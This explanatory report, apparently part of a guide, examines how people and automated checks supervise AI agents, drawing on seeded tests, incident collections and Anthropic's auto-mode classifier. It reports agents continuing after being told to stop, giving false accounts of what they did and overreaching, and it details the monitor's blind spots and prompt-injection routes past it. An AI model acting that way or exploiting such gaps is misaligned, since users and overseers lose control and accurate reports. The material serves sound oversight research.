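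A builder can make the logs more useful by recording how long the user took to answer each prompt, whether they opened the details, whether they had approved the same command before, and whether they undid the action. Actions that users approved and then reversed within an hour would be a good place to look for mistakes. For the charity, the builder could look at new account numbers that the treasurer approved in the evening and cancelled during the bank's 24-hour hold.

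### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm when users approved actions themselves with the harm under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

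Harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested. These data are valuable because they come from real use, but for several reasons auto mode may not be the cause of the difference.

Users chose which mode to use, and Anthropic recommends reviewing an agent's actions by hand during high-stakes changes to live systems. If users were already doing this, manual sessions would contain more dangerous work, and so probably more serious accidents, even if both kinds of review were equally good. Some manual sessions may also have involved little review. A user in manual mode whose standing rules allow any Python command never sees a prompt for one, whereas auto mode sets those broad rules aside.

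Grading only flagged sessions can create a gap between the two modes on its own. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, serious harm occurs in 63 of them, and the safety system flags all 63 plus some harmless sessions. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them contain serious harm. If auto mode sessions run longer and trigger more flags, it might flag 2,625 of them, of which only 2.4% contain serious harm. These are exactly the published percentages, yet the two modes would be equally dangerous per session. The distortion could also hide part of a real benefit. Nobody can tell whether either happened without knowing how many sessions there were in each mode and how many the system flagged.

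The grader was a model, and its mistakes would matter most if they differed between the modes. For example, a record of the automated check blocking several commands could make a session look well supervised and lead the grader to rate the remaining harm more leniently. People could test for this by grading a sample with all signs of the mode removed.

Anthropic could get a better estimate by randomly assigning new accounts one of the two defaults and comparing accounts by the default they received, even if they later switched. This would address the problem of users choosing their mode. Grading a random sample of sessions the system had not flagged would address the other main weakness, though serious harm may be so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

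### Reports of damaged files

Logs miss most of what happens after a command runs, such as the owner of a deleted folder finding there was no backup. Researchers can learn about these consequences from the accounts that people publish. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the source of the earlier figures on automatic approval, collected its 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, mostly from pages for reporting product faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security vulnerabilities. The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

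The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to work out a set of categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its labels against their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest. Only 158 reports described confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had hurt anyone. So not all of the 105 reports in which the user's review contributed to the problem describe accidents. The agent's model was a cause in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, and some reports had more than one cause.

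The reports are very informative about how failures happen. In 28 of them, the agent lost the user's instructions when the software condensed a long session. Summer Yue thought this had happened with her email, so her explanation at least describes a recurring failure. In reports that made the agent's reaction clear, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% gave a false account of events. This is a problem for a user like the treasurer, who learns about the agent's work mainly from its messages. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

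The reports are a much weaker guide to how often harm occurs. Among the cases where *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* could determine when people noticed the harm, about 83% of those affected noticed immediately. But people who never notice that an agent has damaged their files don't report it. The 8% of cases in which the user never found out were recorded only because security researchers reported them, and most involve an agent leaking passwords or keys.

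The same effect distorts comparisons between kinds of harm. Suppose agents wrongly delete files 1,000 times and leak secrets 1,000 times. If people report 5% of the deletions and 0.5% of the leaks, the collection will contain 50 deletions and five leaks, and leaks will look like a minor problem. In the actual study, deletions made up 39% of the harmful operations and leaks 17%, and we can't tell how far the true proportions differ from these.

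Many others have little reason to file a report. Someone who restored a file in ten seconds probably won't bother, and someone who stopped the agent just in time may not think anything happened, although that near miss would be as useful to a researcher as an accident. Employees may not be free to describe what an agent did to their company's systems. People who approved the command that caused the damage may be embarrassed to report it. Those who do are usually complaining to the company that made the product, and have little reason to mention that they hadn't read the prompt. The 105 may therefore understate the role of hurried review.

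People outside software are mostly missing as well. A treasurer whose agent pays the wrong supplier will phone the bank and won't think to open a fault report on GitHub. The supplier, or a donor whose letter the agent forwarded to the wrong address, may not know that an agent was involved. To find these cases, researchers have to look where such people complain, for example in the records of banks, customer support lines and data protection authorities.

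The number of reports for each product is also an unreliable guide to its safety. Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 reports and Cursor in 37, but we can't rank the two by safety without knowing how many people used each product, how much they used it and how easily they could report a fault publicly.

### Using a report to search the logs

Researchers can use one report to decide what to count in the logs. In Yue's account, the user tells the agent to stop, and the agent runs further commands anyway. A builder can use software to find every session in which that happened, without anyone reading the user's email. A simple search for the word "stop" would also pick up instructions such as "stop the server", so the team would need to check a sample. This would give the builder a rate for a failure that is otherwise known from a handful of stories. The builder could also compare the rates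 in different versions of the product to see whether a repair had worked.

The search can also start from the logs. If many users reverse a particular kind of action soon after approving it, the researcher can contact some who have agreed to take part and ask what they thought they were approving. The treasurer might explain that she cancelled a payment because the supplier rang to ask why its details had changed, a reason the logs would not contain.

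All this requires records, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents did. The builder of the charity's agent would have to store the account number for each payment, the invoice it came from, the prompt exactly as it appeared on the treasurer's phone, and her answer. Otherwise, if a supplier complains six months later that it was never paid, nobody could tell whether the agent misread the invoice or the treasurer approved a forged one.

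## Testing how well people supervise agents in experiments

Usage records seldom show which prompts a person should have refused. In a seeded test, the researcher knows which ones because they planted the harmful action among ordinary ones. In terms of the earlier formula, the researcher sets the error rate *e* and measures *n* × *u* × *a*, the share of errors that a person notices, understands and manages to stop.

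### Designing the test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether volunteer treasurers would catch a forged account number. Each participant uses a simulated agent that presents a month's 40 payments and asks for approval as it goes. One of the payments is addressed to a fraudster's account.

The result depends a lot on how hard the forgery is to spot. If the invoice misspells the supplier's name and comes from a bank in another country, approving it is a serious lapse in supervision. If it differs from a genuine invoice by two digits, hardly anyone will refuse it, and approving it is little evidence of inattention. It makes sense to prepare several forgeries, from crude to careful, and to have a few experienced bookkeepers agree beforehand that a treasurer ought to refuse each one. Each forgery also needs a legitimate counterpart, such as a letter from a supplier who really has changed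 banks, because otherwise a participant who refuses every new account number will get a perfect score.

It is harder to make forgeries as rare as they are in real life. The charity might receive one forged invoice in two years, which is too long for a study. Including one forgery among 40 payments already makes them far more common than they really are, yet it yields only one observation per participant. Ten forgeries would yield ten observations, but participants who have found three will start looking for a fourth, and the study will then measure how well people find forgeries they expect.

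The researcher also has to decide whether each participant tries one version of the approval screen or all of them. If everyone tries all of them, differences between careful and careless people cancel out, so the study needs fewer participants. But somebody who has just caught a fraud on one screen will be on guard at the next. Using a separate group for each version avoids this but needs more participants.

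No real money is at risk in a simulation, but researchers can create a similar incentive by tying participants' pay to their decisions. A participant might start with a $20 bonus and lose $5 for each fraudulent payment they approve, and also lose something for each supplier paid late, since a real treasurer has reasons to hurry. Telling participants to "get this month's suppliers paid" also puts them in the treasurer's position, whereas "check these payments for mistakes" would make them act as auditors.

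The researcher then counts how many harmful actions and how many harmless ones people refused, and how long they took. It also helps to ask people afterwards why they refused each action, since some refusals stop harm only by luck. For example, a treasurer might refuse the forged invoice because she thinks she paid it last week.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a seeded test of Claude Code's permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

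The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%, with a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode had let through. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
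|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows how much a person adds once the automated check is in place, which the two headline percentages do not. The tester and auto mode together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Adding the tester therefore stopped about six more dangerous commands in every thousand.

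If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, and the combined rate would have reached 90.5%. They refused only six, so the commands that got past the model were also harder than average for people, possibly because they looked less alarming. This is a general problem with combining checks, and multiplying their failure rates will make the combination look better than it is. However, the testers had to answer every prompt. Someone who sees only the few commands that an automated check is unsure about might do better, but this experiment did not test that.

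People also did worse later in sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue very well, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the command appeared. Fatigue is the likely cause if the timing was random, but if the late commands mostly reached people who clicked through prompts quickly, part of the gap exists because those people were less careful from the start.

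Testing each person on only one command also can't show whether the same people are careful every time. An average of 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven is reliably careful, or that every tester pays attention about one time in seven. A company could assign the reviewing to the careful people if they exist, but if everyone's attention lapses, it would have to change the prompts. To find out which is true, a researcher needs to test each person on several seeded actions.

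Two of the four main objections to the test suggest that ordinary developers would do better than 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own code, and people may read more closely when their own files are at risk. The testers were also paid to get through a session, which gave them an incentive to finish, although Anthropic doesn't say whether their pay depended on speed. But ordinary developers would have to do more than six times better to match auto mode. Some features of the test should also have helped the testers. For example, they knew that somebody was judging their work.

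The third objection is that the commands were plainly dangerous. That makes the human result more worrying, since people who approve an obviously destructive command will probably approve a subtle one. For auto mode, it leaves open whether the check would catch a subtle attack. Willison describes one in which a malicious software package tells the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command looks like routine set-up but fetches a program that steals data, and he can't see how any version of auto mode would prevent it. The setup script in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* looks equally routine and poses the same difficulty for a person. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack auto mode with synthetic examples built to defeat it. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

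Finally, Anthropic sells the product and used the result to argue for a change to it. The vendor recorded the decisions, which guards against miscounting but not against a favourable choice of commands. Anthropic's post doesn't list the commands or give the number of different ones. This affects the 89%, because if the 1,053 testers saw only 20 different commands between them, auto mode was tested on only 20 problems. The post also omits how many safe commands the testers or auto mode refused, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he points out that 11% still got through and wants independent confirmation of the post's claims about resisting malicious instructions.

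For obvious commands, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that none of this is likely to reverse it. It is unclear how far the gap extends to subtle commands, but outsiders could answer much of that question if Anthropic published the commands and the instructions.

### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan ran a seeded test in the same week, on 4 and 5 August 2026, with people who don't work in software. The 113 participants, all living in the United States, each received $10 and supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and wrapped up their travel plans. Eleven of the actions were necessary to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

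Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group allowed or denied each action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the script in advance, approved eight harmless actions and left ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran without a prompt.

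| Permission design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 142 of 238 (60%) | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with doubtful actions passed to the user | 44 | 166 of 308 (54%) | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own standing rules | 35 | 97 of 245 (40%) | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead, including 94% in the group asked to approve every action and 97% in the automated review group.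 So people were not simply refusing everything, which the block rate alone could not have shown.

The standing rules did poorly because most of them only postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and only ten were "do it automatically". An "ask me first" rule leaves the user to decide when there is a prompt on the screen and a reason to say yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, the user had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran under "do it automatically" rules.

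People with standing rules also approved more of the overreach they were asked about, 67% compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Part of this is selection, since anybody firmly against an action had probably banned it and was never asked. But selection can't explain all of it, because the assistant read more people's private messages in the group with standing rules even when those who had banned it are counted. Of the 35 people in that group, ten had banned it, two had allowed it in advance, and 23 had chosen to be asked, of whom 17 said yes. The assistant therefore read the messages of 19 people (54%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) in the group that decided on every action. Yan's data don't show what caused the rest of the difference. One possibility is that people who have written rules feel they have already been careful.

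Some of these approvals went against what people had said a few minutes earlier. Before the simulation, Yan asked everyone how they would want an assistant to behave in similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant with standing rules answered "never" and was later asked to approve that action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, because a $25 lounge pass on a travel day is more tempting than an unnamed "optional add-on". Participants' ratings of the product were also a poor guide to how well it protected them, since they reported a strong sense of control in all three designs, including the one that blocked least.

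The study has weaknesses, most of which Yan discusses. Nobody's money or messages were at stake. Yan assigned the first recruits at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, to bring it closer in size to the others. The gap was even larger among the original recruits, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

The definition of overreach matters too. Yan counted anything the task didn't require, including a call to the airport to confirm the flight. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of the 34 people allowed that call, and many of them were probably glad of it. Excluding the call raises the group's block rate from 60% to 68%. People may approve an action because they weren't paying attention or because they reasonably wanted the help, and the researcher should ask which before counting the approval as a failure. Yan showed participants a final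 list of what the assistant had done and asked whether they were fine with each item, a useful step to copy.

### Why people did so much better in one test than in the other

When people had to approve every action, they refused 60% of the harmful ones in Yan's test and 13.6% in Anthropic's. Most of this gap was there before testers had time to get tired, since Anthropic's refused only about 17% even early in the session. The tests also differed in length, with 18 prompts in Yan's and 50 in Anthropic's, and in several other ways.

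| | Anthropic's test | Yan's test |
|---|---|---|
| What people were doing | A coding task, interrupted by prompts | Deciding about an assistant's actions |
| Harmful actions | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt described | A command | A consequence, such as buying a $25 lounge pass |
| What a bad approval would have meant | Clear danger, had the command been real | Mostly small costs and intrusions |

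The difference in the task is probably the most important. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". They had nothing else to do, whereas Anthropic's testers had code to write and had to answer the prompts to finish it. Because more than a third of the assistant's actions in Yan's study were overreach, participants also had regular reminders that it could go too far, while a tester at Anthropic might have approved dozens of harmless commands with no sign that anything was ever wrong.

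The prompts differed in how easily people could understand them. Almost anyone can judge a request to post publicly that they are travelling, and 27 of the 34 people who were asked about every action refused it. Judging a command takes training and some thought. In the formula, *u* was close to one for Yan's participants, so they only needed to pay attention and care about the answer.

The two studies differed in all these ways at once, and in their participants, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. A better comparison would change one thing at a time, for instance by rerunning Yan's day with 60 actions and a single case of overreach, or by giving the participants an email to write while the assistant works. Until then, Yan's 60% is best read as what people manage when supervision is their whole job, and Anthropic's 13.6% as what they manage when it interrupts other work.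 The charity's treasurer, who answers prompts on her phone after a day at work, is probably closer to the second situation.

### Counting refusals of safe actions

A better permission prompt should make people refuse more harmful actions without making them refuse everything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment that measured both. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

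Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four prompt designs, each judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
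| The same facts, with one statement of what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Each more detailed prompt led people to stop more harmful requests but also to refuse more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare harm is. Suppose a real agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful. Moving from the shortest prompt to the most detailed would stop about 1.5 more of the five, and would lead people to refuse about 58 more of the 995 harmless ones. That is roughly 38 unnecessary refusals for each additional harm prevented. People would also spend around 17 seconds more on each request, or nearly five hours in all. This may be acceptable for bank payments, but for edits to a draft document it would drive people to switch the prompts off.

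Half the requests in this test were harmful, so these rates probably overstate how alert people would be in ordinary use. The shortest prompts also left out the restriction that made some requests forbidden, so people who saw those prompts couldn't enforce it. The fairest comparison is between the prompts in the last two rows, which contain the same facts. The fullest prompt did about eight points better, but the 95% interval runs from 20 points better to four points worse. The experiment therefore gives good reason to show people the restriction and the history, but only weak evidence about how best to arrange them.

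### Faster and more confident, with no more errors found

People often judge an agent's work after the agent has finished. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and shows a record of its steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

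In the opening study, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed. The team then tested three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the percentages are only a rough guide, and people's comments are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an outline of sensible steps can fail to show that one of them went badly.

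In the last study, the team built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the ordinary record. Each person judged four answers with each, two right and two wrong. When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall, they judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary record, a difference of two answers out of 48.

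The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The gain of two answers came entirely from correct answers that people had rejected with the old version. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was also higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. These results are tentative because only 12 people took part, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Still, a company that had measured only speed and confidence would have thought the new interface a success. The team made the highlights and checklists by hand from the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist repeated the claim. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence.

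### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites use dark patterns, such as pre-ticked boxes, confusing questions or false deadlines, to push people into choices they would not otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and asked 22 people to do eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator. To oversee it, people watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with it. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

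People avoided more of the tricks when overseeing the agent than when working alone. For example, 80% of overseers avoided a harmful pre-ticked default, compared with 33% of people working alone. The paper counts an improvement on 14 of the 16 sites, but that includes four where everyone avoided the trick in both conditions. Avoidance rose on 10 sites and fell on two. Only 10 to 12 people met each trick in each condition, so the percentages for individual tricks are rough.

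It is less clear that the overseers deserve the credit. In an earlier phase, Tang and colleagues had run Operator without a person. It avoided the trick on 11 sites and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. With a person watching, avoidance was above 90% on each of those 11 sites, but ranged from 25% to 82% on the five where the agent had stopped to ask. Much of the pair's success may therefore have been the agent's own, and the person made the most difference where the agent handed over the decision. On four of those five sites, people still did better with the agent than alone, but they did worse on the one that falsely implied they had to register.

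Yan's automated design produced a similar pattern. The model passed every case of overreach to users, who then approved 46% of them. An experiment that only compares people working alone with people using an agent will miss this, so it needs a third condition in which the agent works alone.

People also noticed less when overseeing the agent. Asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, 66% said no, compared with 59% after working alone. One overseer explained that because the agent had clicked on a product, "I did not even see other ones." Many avoided a trick only because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms. That is a reasonable habit, but the study had no honest websites for comparison, so it can't show how often it would have stopped a harmless task.

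### When the agent should ask

An agent may ask for confirmation at every step, only at the end, or at chosen points in between. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. People checked the result, looked back for the first wrong step, corrected it and let the agent redo everything after it. Based on this, the team built a model that estimates how long each stage takes and how often the agent errs, then places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time. They tested confirmation at chosen points with 48 people from a university community.

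On average, participants finished 13.5% faster with the chosen checkpoints than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from tasks with early mistakes, which were about 29% faster with checkpoints, while tasks with late mistakes were 4.5% slower. For example, the study's shopping task had eight steps, and the agent needed about 20 seconds to redo each one. If the second step is wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, or about 140 seconds of work. A check after the fourth step reduces that to three steps and 60 seconds. If the seventh step is wrong, the earlier check saves no rework and adds the time spent checking.

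These results are about time, and the best schedule for saving time can be a poor one for preventing harm. In the charity's case, the payment is the last step and the one step the treasurer may be unable to undo, but a model that counts only seconds gives little reason to stop just before it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose including money and risk in the model and requiring checks before high-stakes actions. In their survey, 83% agreed that the checkpoints helped prevent harmful errors, but nothing in the experiment could do harm, so this is an opinion about the design.

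### How many people a comparison needs

Most of these studies were too small to distinguish between similar designs. The number of people needed depends on the two rates the researcher hopes to tell apart. Suppose 15% of people refuse a dangerous prompt with the old design, and the team would consider a new design worthwhile if 25% refused it. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and aim for 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the study will detect it four times out of five. The number of people needed for each design is then approximately

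*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen risk and power. Here that gives 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01, or about 250 people per design. Comparing two designs takes 500 people, each seeing one seeded prompt.

The denominator is the square of the difference, so smaller improvements take much larger samples to detect. Telling 15% from 20% takes about 900 people per design. To confirm the drop in approved harmful requests from 32.5% to 24.2%, the study of the four prompts would have needed about 455 harmful decisions per design, if the decisions were independent. It had 120, from only 20 people.

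Giving each person several seeded actions reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's decisions are more alike than different people's. If *m* is the number of seeded actions per person, and *r* measures how alike one person's decisions are (from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical), the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as many decisions. With seven seeded actions each and an *r* of 0.3, that factor is 2.8, so the 250 decisions become 700, which 100 people can supply. This takes 150 fewer people per design, but participants now encounter harmful actions seven times in a session and will probably be more alert than real users.

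A small study can also mislead when it finds no difference. If two groups of 30 refuse at similar rates, the new design may still be much worse than the old one. A team that wants to show that a cheaper or less intrusive prompt is just as safe has to decide beforehand how much worse it would tolerate, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger gap. Yan set no such margin and therefore does not claim that the three designs were equally good at letting the necessary actions through.

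## Turning findings into changes in the agent

If a seeded test shows that six out of nine treasurers approve a forged account number, the team still has to decide what to change. The easiest changes, such as a longer prompt or a line in the help pages, usually depend most on the treasurer's attention. A written procedure requires the team to consider stronger changes first and to check afterwards whether the chosen change worked.

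### From a finding to a test

The team first rewrites the finding as a hazard, in one sentence that states the situation, what the person does and the harm that follows. For example, "When an email gives a new account number for a known supplier, the treasurer checks it only against that email and approves it, so the charity pays a fraudster" shows where to act and what a test has to reproduce. "Users find the approval screen confusing" is too vague for the team to work out what to change or when the problem is fixed.

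The team then considers possible responses from strongest to weakest. It adapts this order from workplace safety engineers, who try to remove a danger before guarding against it and turn to protective equipment last.

1. **Remove the action.** Nobody can trick an agent into changing an account number if it has no means of changing one. Willison worries most about attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads, and for that reason wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.
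2. **Contain the action or make it reversible.** The mistake still happens but does less damage, for example because the agent works on a copy of the files or the bank holds the payment for a day.
3. **Check the action automatically.** Software can compare it with a rule, or a model can judge it, and neither gets tired. But a check covers only what it measures. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed before averaging the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the error only when they read how the agent had worked.
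4. **Ask a person.** This works if the question comes rarely and gives the person what they need to answer it.
5. **Warn.** A warning leaves the person to remember it, recognise the moment it applies to and know what to do.

In the earlier formula, removing an action sets *e* to zero for that action, and making an action reversible raises *a*. An automatic check stops some errors before a person has to do anything. Asking and warning depend on *n* and *u*, the chances that somebody notices the error and understands it. A strong response may reduce the agent's usefulness too much. In that case the team can reasonably reject it, but should write down why.

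Each hazard also needs an owner, because 15 of the 35 builders at IBM described risks that were another team's responsibility or nobody's. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign responsibility for oversight only when they also provide the time, training and authority to carry it out. The owner should be a named person who can delay a release or halt the agent.

Finally, the team repeats the test that produced the finding, with new participants, since the earlier ones now know about the forgery. It should run the test again whenever the model changes. Here is how the record for the charity's agent might look, with invented figures:

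| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | When an email gives a new account number for a known supplier, the treasurer compares it only with that email and approves it, so the charity pays a fraudster |
| Evidence | Six of nine treasurers approved a forged number in a seeded test; two of 12 interviewees had ever phoned a supplier to check one |
| Remove the action | Adopted: the agent can no longer add or change account numbers, and the treasurer enters them herself, about twice a month |
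| Contain or reverse it | Adopted: the bank still holds a first payment for 24 hours, and the alert on her phone now opens a page with a cancel button |
| Check it automatically | Rejected for now: software could check the sender's address, but a fraudster may write from the supplier's own hacked mailbox |
| Ask a person | Adopted: the page where she enters a number shows the old number and the supplier's phone number from past invoices, and asks whom she spoke to |
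| Warn | Rejected: no interviewee had opened the help pages |
| Owner | Janet Pugh, who runs the connection to the bank and can delay a release |
| Test | Twenty new treasurers each handle one forged and one genuine change; to pass, at most two may pay the forged account and at least 18 must pay the genuine one |
| Result | Failed: five paid the forged account, and all 20 paid the genuine one |
| Next step | A second person at the charity releases the first payment to any new account; test again |

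Taking the action away from the agent moved part of the hazard to the treasurer, who can copy a forged number from the email as easily as the agent could. After the failed test, the team went back up the list and strengthened the hold on the payment instead of adding a red banner to the page. The second person may also approve out of habit, so the next test has to include a second person.

A pass would also have been modest evidence. If two of 20 treasurers had paid the forged account, the true rate could still have been as high as 28%. That would be much better than six out of nine, but the charity would be unwise to drop the 24-hour hold because of that result.

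### How Claude Code stopped asking about every action

Anthropic's changes to Claude Code are a well-documented case of a developer using findings about users to change an agent. Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file write and command. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched these checks off or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. Users could also run the agent in a sandbox, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sandbox needs configuring for each new capability and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation.

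Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for its Team plan on 24 March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a middle path between approving every action and checking none. All Claude Code users could turn it on from 10 July, and from 14 August it was the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team. People who had set their own default kept it. Large organisations still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

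On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The announcement, at the top of the August article, notes that the article's data are specific to Claude Code. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the published comparison with human reviewers covers coding, and many people who use the other apps have never written a program. In the order of responses, Anthropic moved most decisions from asking a person to checking automatically.

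### How auto mode decides

Anthropic lets the agent read and search files without the automated check, since this changes nothing. The agent can also edit files inside the project without the check, because developers can review and undo the edits with version control, the software that keeps earlier versions of their code. Most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and changing files elsewhere, go to a model that allows or blocks them.

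That model reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate tool scans that material and warns the agent if anything looks like an attempt to take control. But the model can't tell where the agent got a detail. If the user never named a particular job, the model can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. A check built this way would not catch a misread invoice, since it would see the account number but not the invoice.

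The check has two passes. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses in return for far fewer interruptions. That may suit a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day. At the same rates, the first pass alone would raise only three or four false alarms a month on the charity's 40 payments, so the builder of a payment agent might well prefer that stricter version.

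When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If it's running without an interface for asking a user, it ends the run. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 mistaken blocks. A session that reaches that limit much sooner has probably hit a real problem or a kind of task that the check regularly misjudges, and either is worth a researcher's attention.

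Users can keep some decisions for themselves. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that block an action or require the agent to ask first apply before the action reaches the model. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers who keep some checks of their own. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. One at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads each of the agent's code reviews before it goes to a colleague. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Because the article promotes auto mode, these exceptions are more informative than the customers' praise.

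### Where the check still fails

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the recorded history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

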